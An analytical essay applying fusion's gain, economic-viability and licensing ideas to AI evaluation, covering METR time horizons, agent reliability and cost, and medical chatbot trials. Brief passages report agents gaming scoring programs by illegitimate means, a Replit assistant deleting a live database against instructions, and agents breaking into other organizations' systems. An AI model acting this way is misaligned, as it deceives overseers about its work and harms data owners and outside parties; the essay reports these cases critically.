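*Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* defines economic Q as the rate at which a plant earns money divided by the rate at which it spends it, so a plant breaks even at 1. Dennis Whyte, a nuclear engineer, and Andrew Lo, an economist, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the measure with four colleagues. In *Researchers propose ‘economic Q’ metric for judging fusion power plant viability*, Lo told Physics World that fusion will not get the funding it needs unless researchers translate technical requirements into economic consequences.

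Lawson made his criterion independent of a machine's size by calculating power per unit of volume. Whyte, Lo and colleagues instead calculate money per square meter of the surface around the plasma, because all the fusion energy has to leave through it. The plant earns its income from that energy, but the energy also wears out the surface, which for ARC is the inner wall of the vacuum vessel.

The model has ten parameters. Four concern the wall: the fusion power passing through each square meter (p), the total energy a square meter can take before it fails (X), the time it takes to replace the wall (τ), and the cost of replacing it. Two are the share of fusion power that becomes salable energy and the cost of fuel targets, which laser plants use up and most magnetic plants don't need. The remaining four are the construction cost, the plant's lifetime, the real interest rate, and the price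 of energy.

A wall lasts X / p years and takes τ years to replace, so the plant runs for this share of the time:

U = 1 / (1 + p × τ / X)

Economic Q is then

income / (fuel targets + wall replacement + fixed costs)

Income is the energy sold times its price. Fixed costs are the yearly payments that repay the construction cost with interest, plus regular expenses such as staff.

The paper's base case assumes a power density of 4 MW per square meter. At that density, the wall reaches its limit of 3.125 megawatt-years per square meter in a little over nine months. Replacing it takes about five weeks, so the plant runs 89 percent of the time. The plant turns 40 percent of its fusion power into net electricity and sells it at $100 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $1.24 million per square meter per year. New walls cost $0.34 million a year. The plant costs $10 million per square meter to build,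 and repaying that over 30 years at 2 percent real interest takes another $0.45 million a year. Dividing revenue by total cost gives an economic Q of 1.24 / 0.79, or about 1.6.

At a power density of 1.9, the same plant only breaks even. Its walls last longer, but income falls by about half while the loan payments stay the same. The paper concludes that running a plant at low power density to spare its walls does not pay, and that replacing the walls cheaply and quickly matters more than making them extremely durable. Replacement should take no more than about three months, whereas changing the shielding blocks inside ITER would take two years.

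Scientific gain affects this calculation mainly through the share of fusion power that becomes net electricity, since a plant with a higher gain uses less of its electricity for heating. Suppose the base-case plant has ARC's gain of 51 and heating systems that are 50 percent efficient. Lowering the gain to 10 would reduce the net share from 40 to 24 percent and economic Q from 1.6 to about 0.94, so the plant would lose money. Raising the gain to infinity would lift economic Q only to 1.7.

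The paper also lists an earlier version of ARC with the same fusion power and net output as the current design. It estimates that version's cost at $3.4 billion, a figure taken from a study of a similar machine. With that cost and the base-case assumptions about walls, prices and interest, ARC's economic Q would be about 1.26. If fusion power were 900 MW, the low prediction, economic Q would be 1.03, barely above break-even, even though scientific gain would still be almost four times ITER's target. At the design power, raising the real interest rate from 2 to 5 percent would turn the small surplus into a small loss.

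These results are rough because nobody has built a fusion power plant or replaced the wall of one. The authors complain that they had to take most of their cost figures for past machines from news articles and sites such as Wikipedia. They are all affiliated with a firm that advises investors in fusion, so they have an interest in the field's prospects, although their model shows losses as readily as profits. They describe an economic Q of at least 1 as necessary but not sufficient, and leave out some early expenses, including development and the cost of meeting regulations.

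### Permission to operate

Economic Q, like engineering gain, does not measure safety. *Enhanced alpha channeling with spin-polarized fuel* models ARC as burning only 0.5 percent of the tritium fed to the plasma. To burn 170 grams a day, the plant would have to feed in about 34 kilograms each day and recover nearly all of it for reuse. A plant that burned 5 percent would handle a tenth as much tritium for the same fusion power.

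Economic Q can improve even as a hazard grows. Doubling the base-case plant's power density from 1.9 to about 4 takes it from break-even to profit, but also wears out its walls about twice as fast. Neutrons make the walls radioactive, so workers must remove and store about twice as much radioactive metal each year, although the amount per unit of electricity stays about the same.

In the United States, regulators decide whether a fusion plant is safe enough to operate. In April 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover the materials that particle accelerators produce, rather than its rules for conventional nuclear reactors. Congress wrote this approach into law in 2024. A conventional reactor relies on a chain reaction and its fuel stays dangerously hot after shutdown, whereas a fusion plasma has no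 chain reaction and goes out within seconds if its confinement fails. The main hazards of a fusion plant are tritium, the parts that neutrons have made radioactive, and the neutrons themselves, which require thick shielding.

An applicant for a license must show that its equipment and procedures protect workers and the public, and that its staff are trained to handle the material. The licensed operation may generally expose a member of the public to no more than 1 millisievert of radiation a year. Large holdings of radioactive material can also require an emergency plan and money set aside for cleanup. The applicant does not have to show any energy gain. SPARC needs permission to use tritium even though it will never generate electricity, and ARC could not compensate for inadequate shielding by raising its engineering gain from 4 to 5.

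Most states have taken over this kind of licensing by agreement with the commission, including Massachusetts, where SPARC stands; Virginia, where ARC is to be built; and Washington, home of the fusion company Helion. Expert review of a design is separate from licensing. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity* reports that a panel of 14 independent experts examined ARC's early design for the US Department of Energy, which funds fusion companies but does not license their plants.

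The license is therefore the closest fusion counterpart to calling an AI system "safe to deploy." Like a safety case, a license application covers a particular use in a particular setting, and the regulator can attach conditions, inspect the site and withdraw permission later. Engineering gain and economic Q correspond to usefulness, the other part of deployment readiness. A plant needs both a license and a profit, and neither guarantees the other.

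## Software agents: benchmark success and useful work

A software agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents are the closest AI parallel to fusion's two gains, because hours of skilled human work can measure both an agent's output and the effort of instructing and checking it. Agents therefore come close to meeting the first of the five conditions, a shared unit. It is harder to find a known conversion from an agent's benchmark score to the hours it saves at work.

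### How METR computes a time horizon

METR already reports benchmark results in human time, as time horizons, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization arrives at one. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

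p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

H is the 50 percent horizon, since p is one half when t equals H. The exponent b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80 percent horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. Neither horizon is the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, according to an online encyclopedia's table of METR's results. By these estimates, a user who wants the agent to succeed 80 percent of the time rather than 50 percent has to give it tasks about one fourteenth as long. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the revised 50 percent horizon as about 12 hours.

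Developers have since released much stronger models, but METR's tasks are too short to measure them well. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert notes that METR's report on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has no 80 percent figure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the March correction lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to a fifth but had less effect on earlier models. As agents solve nearly all the tasks, the estimates depend increasingly on statistical assumptions.

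The gap between the two horizons used to be smaller. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found 80 percent horizons about five times shorter than 50 percent ones. GPT-5 fitted that pattern in August 2025, when *tdko's Shortform* reported a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. METR says the trends in the two horizons remain very similar. Opus 4.6 looks like an exception, but one model on a nearly exhausted set of tasks is weak evidence that reliability is falling further behind.

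Many jobs need a success rate above 80 percent. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could badly distort the estimate. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 from the original pair of figures gives a horizon of about 14 minutes at 90 percent and 9 seconds at 99 percent. The 9-second figure is too uncertain to take literally, but an employer who needs 99 percent has no better estimate.

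Human time is also a less consistent unit than fusion's megawatts, because the same proportional increase in task length adds much more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

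METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result, and the people who set the times had no more background than a new hire would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using a program to score it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. It added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design a new test for AI models. METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated the performance of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year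 before.

### The setup is part of the score

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which passes it information, runs its tools and stores its notes. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much that software can matter. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the benchmark with two setups. In the standard setup, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features, which carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

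ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. At a low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5 percent on the standard setup and 98 percent on the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI had already noticed the setup's effect on scores with GPT-5.6 Sol, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

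Both scores are legitimate. The standard setup allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapted one is closer to what a customer would use. But readers need to know which setup produced a figure, and the opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9 percent without identifying the setup.

The second condition, a movable boundary, works differently here than in fusion, where a wider boundary always lowered the gain. Widening the boundary to include the model's memory software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points. For GPT-6 Astra, the better result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. A deployed agent may therefore do better than its standard score suggests if the software around it is good and the work resembles the test. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

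### Reliability as accuracy rises

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds on average. An agent that always solves the same nine tasks out of ten gets the same score as one that fails on a random tenth of its attempts, although the first is far easier to work with. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

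The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What changed in newer models |
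|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats | Most models already coped with failures and new formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was and compared this with the result | Confidence matched average success better; mixed results in telling good answers from bad |
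| Safety | Had an AI model look for broken rules and rate their severity | Markedly fewer violations, with rare serious ones remaining |

Their measure of consistent outcomes separates reliability from accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, the agent scores (2p − 1)² on that task. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, but four successes score only 0.36. An agent that always fails a task is useless for it, but the failure is consistent, so a user soon learns not to give the agent that task.

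The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but the reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still score well. Keeping safety separate matches the division of readiness into usefulness and safety, although "safety" here covers only the damage an agent does while failing at a legitimate task.

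Consistency comes close to breaking the fourth condition, that raising the first measure never lowers the second. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. A larger model may still succeed more often on average, but a company that has to audit every step may prefer the smaller one.

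Two benchmarks are a narrow base for the paper's claim of an "industry-wide plateau", especially as one has only 26 tasks and the researchers tried only one software setup on each benchmark. Faulty tests can also make agents look unreliable. When the researchers removed the faulty airline tasks, most agents' predictability improved, because wrong answer keys no longer penalized agents that were confident and right. The finding that reliability lags accuracy is probably sound, but better tests could change the size of the lag.

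### Measurements at work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, with AI tools far weaker than today's. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. When they used AI, they spent less time writing code but more time prompting, waiting and reviewing, and they accepted fewer than half of its suggestions.

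The trial's most lasting lesson is that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work. Even after finishing, they thought it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The speed result itself soon went out of date. In a follow-up that METR published in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. By holding back tasks, the developers broke the fifth condition, no reaction to being measured.

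OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents used by the company's own researchers completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied too much by kind of work for a team to plan around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those in writing code that serves models to users.

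An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company calculated such success rates in September. An AI classifier judged whether each session had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Because the classifier was also an AI, it could make the same mistakes as the agent. Researchers have also been choosing to delegate harder work, so a success rate can understate how much the agents have improved.

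These figures allow a rough test of whether a time horizon predicts success at work. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 implies a success rate of about 70 percent on three-hour tasks. OpenAI's researchers used newer models in October and succeeded on 46 percent of tasks of about that length. The difference is partly because OpenAI's figure excludes successes that needed help, and partly because the work depends on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that no benchmark task requires.

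Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap. He estimates that at 80 percent success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, which extends the trend beyond the range that METR considers reliable. Still, his comparison agrees with the simpler one on the direction of the gap.

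AI models also did worse in other tests of real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two lead its index of AI capabilities. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automated scoring of SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, because the code was of poor quality or broke conventions.

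### An effort gain for agents

A simple ratio can connect success rates with hours saved. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from any company's records. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand. A person spends c hours instructing the agent and checking its work, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task by hand. The effort gain is the time without the agent divided by the average time with it:

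G = h / (c + (1 − p) × h)

At OpenAI's success rate of 46 percent, the person redoes 54 percent of the tasks. If each task takes three hours, redoing the failures takes an average of 1.62 hours per task. With half an hour of instructing and checking, the total is 2.12 hours and G is 1.42. If instructing and checking take an hour and a half, the total is 3.12 hours and G drops to 0.96, so using the agent takes longer than working without it, even though its success rate hasn't changed.

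| Success rate (p) | G when c is 0.5 hours | G when c is 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 46% | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 2.73 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 6.00 | 2.00 |

Checking an agent's work corresponds to recirculating power in a fusion plant, because people must put in time to get time back. G − 1, the hours saved divided by the hours spent, has the same form as engineering gain, the electricity sold divided by the electricity fed back. G itself breaks even at 1, as engineering gain does under the other convention.

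The last row of the table shows a limit like the one in the ARC design, where pumps and refrigerators cap the engineering gain. Even an agent that never fails cannot save more than half the time if people spend an hour and a half instructing it and checking its work on each three-hour task. The agent saves time only if c is less than p × h. At a success rate of 46 percent, c must be below about 1 hour 23 minutes for a three-hour task. METR's 2025 developers, who took 19 percent longer with AI, had a gain of about 0.84.

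Glyph's fraction, described in the first section, assumes that the user keeps asking until the answer is right. This assumption would make low success rates look better, but more attempts often don't help. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The user would have to do the tasks in the failing third by hand.

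People can also benefit from such a pattern if they can recognize in advance which tasks will fail. In the bad case from the table, the agent succeeds on 46 percent of tasks, and instructing and checking take an hour and a half. If the person delegates only the tasks that will succeed and does the others by hand from the start, the average time falls from 3.12 to 2.31 hours and G rises from 0.96 to 1.30. Predictability should be measured separately because it can produce this gain without any improvement in the agent's capability.

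### What the ratio leaves out

The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose the checker misses half of them, with p at 46 percent and c at half an hour. The person then redoes fewer tasks, so the average time falls to 1.31 hours and G rises from 1.42 to 2.29. A company that tracked only hours would see this careless checking as a productivity gain, even though 27 percent of the finished work is wrong.

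Even benchmark scoring programs miss some failures. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours because the agents had satisfied the scoring program by illegitimate means. METR can assign several reviewers to a suspicious run, but an office that adopted an agent to save time may have no one to check its work.

Rare but severe failures are even harder to detect. Suppose that one task in a thousand ends with the agent destroying data that takes 2,000 hours to restore. That adds two hours to the average task. With an 80 percent success rate and half an hour of instructing and checking, G falls from 2.73 to 0.97. Yet a trial of 246 tasks, the size of METR's, would have a nearly four in five chance of containing no such failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the company Replit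 deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

The owner of a lost database can measure the loss in hours, but that measure doesn't work for harm to people outside the company. During tests in 2026, for example, some agents broke into other organizations' systems. A high effort gain does not justify such harm.

The ratio also excludes the cost of running the agent. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, four times the mid-August figure. That equals 12 hours of work for someone whose time costs $200 an hour. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, but an outside customer with the same usage and labor costs would have to save more than 12 hours of work each day to save money.

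### Whether better models make checking cheaper

The table treats the success rate and the time spent checking as separate, but a more capable model might improve both. It can test its own code, explain its changes and flag parts that may be wrong. If an agent's success rate rose from 46 to 80 percent and the time spent instructing and checking it fell from an hour and a half to half an hour, G would almost triple, from 0.96 to 2.73. On this view, a separate measure of reliability is useful only for now, because a sufficiently capable agent would rarely fail and would flag its few failures.

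Some of the evidence supports this. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely, and that the most capable models break the fewest rules. People may hardly need to check results that a program can verify.

But confidence scores can be accurate on average and still be of little help to the person checking the work. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of its tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which results to check first. Scores save time when they distinguish good answers from bad ones. On GAIA, agents' ability to do this had not clearly improved, and in some of the newest models it had become worse.

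Longer tasks may also need more supervision, which would cancel some of the benefit. Dividing the formula by h shows that G depends only on the success rate and the ratio c / h. A 30-hour task that takes 5 hours to instruct and check has the same gain as a 3-hour task that takes half an hour, if the success rate is the same. A longer time horizon therefore raises the gain only if supervision grows more slowly than the work. OpenAI's September report gives some reason to doubt that it does, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That figure covers the six months to July, and agents have improved since.

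The counter-view is strongest for code with good automatic tests and weakest for work such as choosing a research direction, where a mistake may take months to show. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, wrote that users need a higher success rate when results are hard to verify and failures are expensive. Most people seem to act accordingly at work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) reported from its polling that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

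## Medical chatbots: the model alone and the model with a user

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms can't test its answer the way software developers can usually run an agent's code, and they may not know which symptoms to mention. To measure how much this matters, researchers led by the University of Oxford gave the same medical task to language models alone and to members of the public using those models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026; preprint 2025) reports that the models usually identified the illness when they worked alone, but people using them did no better than people without them.

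### One task, two scores

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. For each, they agreed on the right course of action from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions they had in mind for each. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also scored the models alone by giving them the full text of each scenario and asking the same questions.

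| Share of cases with a correct answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition, user's final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Course of action, user's final answer | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

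The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one at most about 48 percent of the time. All groups chose the right course of action about 43 percent of the time, and no chatbot made a significant difference. Participants in every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the case, which is a safety problem.

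A chatbot can be said to break even when its users do as well as they would have without it. By that test, these chatbots roughly broke even on choosing a course of action and fell below break-even on naming conditions. The models' average score of 94.9 percent on conditions does not show this, because it involves no comparison with unaided people.

### How correct answers were lost

The models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when they were given the whole scenario, but in only about 69 percent of conversations with users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 users had left important information out of their first message. Only seven of those 16 supplied more symptoms later.

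The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users lost about half of the remaining correct answers when they decided what to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39 percent were correct, so users picked correct suggestions only slightly more often than they would have at random. One user explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

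Doctors avoid much of the first loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients at outpatient clinics. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. A benchmark that supplies the full history doesn't test whether a model can obtain it by asking questions.

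### Looking for an efficiency factor

The trial meets the first two of the five conditions for applying the fusion distinction to AI. Both scores are percentages based on the same ten scenarios and marked against the same answers, but one covers only the model and the other also includes its user. This is the closest AI equivalent to moving the boundary outward from the plasma in fusion.

The third condition, a known conversion, would require something like the efficiency of a laser or a turbine. One can try to calculate it. About 72 percent of the correct answers survived the conversation and about 50 percent of those survived the user's choice, so

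0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

The calculation is rough, since some users may have thought of a condition without the model's help. By this estimate, a perfect model would raise the users' score only from 34.5 to about 36 percent if the losses stayed the same. A chatbot that drew out all the necessary information would raise it to about 48 percent, roughly what the control group achieved with no chatbot. To do much better, the chatbot would also have to help users recognize the right answer.

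However, these factors cannot predict another result. An engineer can measure a laser's efficiency once and use it at any scientific gain. In the trial, users kept about 36 percent of the models' accuracy in naming conditions but about 76 percent in choosing a course of action, although the same people did both in the same conversations. The loss also depends on wording, as the two hemorrhage conversations show, and possibly on the model. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions when tested alone, but Command R+ named them most often in conversation. The margins of error overlap, so this only hints that the fourth condition, no reversal, might fail. To find the factor for a new chatbot, its developer would have to test it with people, which would already measure the result that the factor was supposed to predict.

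Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper substitutes for human users. They first scored the models on 236 questions matched to the study's scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions for a scenario that fewer than 20 percent of its users got right.

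The researchers then had another language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real users. Their choices also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for real users when choosing a course of action, and no easier when naming conditions. Simulated users may still be useful for finding faults, but in this trial they did not predict how real users performed.

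### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now old. They expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but do not know whether users will benefit. Researchers in mainland China have studied nearly the same question in a trial of DeepSeek's v3 and r1 models. According to the trial's record on Syfrah (2025), a website that lists clinical trials, they planned to recruit 6,360 lay participants, compared DeepSeek with a search engine and ended the trial in July 2025. The record contains no results.

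More recent models have been tested without users, and even those scores are unstable. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of emergencies. That figure comes from 64 answers to variants of four cases. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the original four cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models recommended too little urgency in 17 percent of answers in the original format and in 50 percent of free-text answers.

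Much of that difference depends on how one scores a written answer. The free-text answers that counted as failures all recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scorers classed as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. The answer format can therefore raise or lower the measured risk. The patient's wording matters as well. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care when users played down their symptoms or said that relatives did.

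### Chatbots that ask the questions

A chatbot can reduce the first loss if its developer has it interview the patient. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study that randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information, mostly by asking follow-up questions. The chatbot listed five possible diagnoses, and the list counted as accurate if it included the one a clinician had given the user. By this measure, the four versions that drew out more information were 28 percent more accurate on average than the one that let users lead. The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations but could not ask their own questions.

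Good design recovers part of the accuracy that Bean's participants lost. But the study scored the chatbot's list, not the users' conclusions from it, so its boundary lies at the second row of the table above. The accuracy figures also rely on users' own reports of their diagnoses.

A second Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), compared a plain chatbot with a structured one that led users through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the users who answered a survey, 74 percent felt prepared after using the structured version and 57 percent after the plain one. Clinicians also rated the structured version's conversations as more complete. The clinicians' and users' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, so neither could replace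 the other. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether either version breaks even.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomized trial, which covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese public hospital. Some patients, chosen at random, were offered a chatbot before their appointments, and 17 percent of them used it. The chatbot nearly always included warnings when it discussed antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation. Among all patients offered the chatbot, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 percent, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent.

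Doctors found that patients with access to the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly, but these patients were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Total spending did not change, and patients showed no sign of worse health in the short term. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off, because some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary and some of the extra tests useless. No benchmark score would have predicted these effects, which came largely from the chatbot's caution about medicines rather than its medical knowledge.

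### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence of benefit comes from AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for clinicians at its Nairobi clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat most patients there. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice that the officer may ignore, and a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

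*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, so both had an interest in the result. On follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

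A randomized trial then tested whether patients fared better. Researchers from a Kenyan medical research program, the University of Birmingham and the health nonprofit PATH ran it with Penda, and none of the authors worked for OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, covers 9,691 patients whom 103 clinical officers saw between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group.

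Patients in the two groups came from the clinics in different proportions. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers found 23 percent lower odds of failure with AI, but the uncertainty ranged from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The tool may therefore prevent a few failures per thousand patients or none. Reviewers did judge the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often, which supports the earlier finding about errors.

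As in the Oxford trial, some good advice had no effect. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The panel also rated 42 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The researchers found no serious harm from the tool but noted that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

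A 14-day measure can also miss benefits. A Penda clinician told the public radio network Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect without AI Consult. The child might need surgery, and such a diagnosis can matter long after two weeks.

### How regulators treat intended use

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 95 percent of the Oxford scenarios by itself, but in at most 34.5 percent with members of the public. When trained clinicians used it as a check, it reduced errors. A single verdict on whether GPT-4o is "ready for medicine" would therefore be wrong for at least one of these uses. Medical regulators avoid giving one by judging a product for its intended use, the use its maker offers it for, rather than for its general ability.

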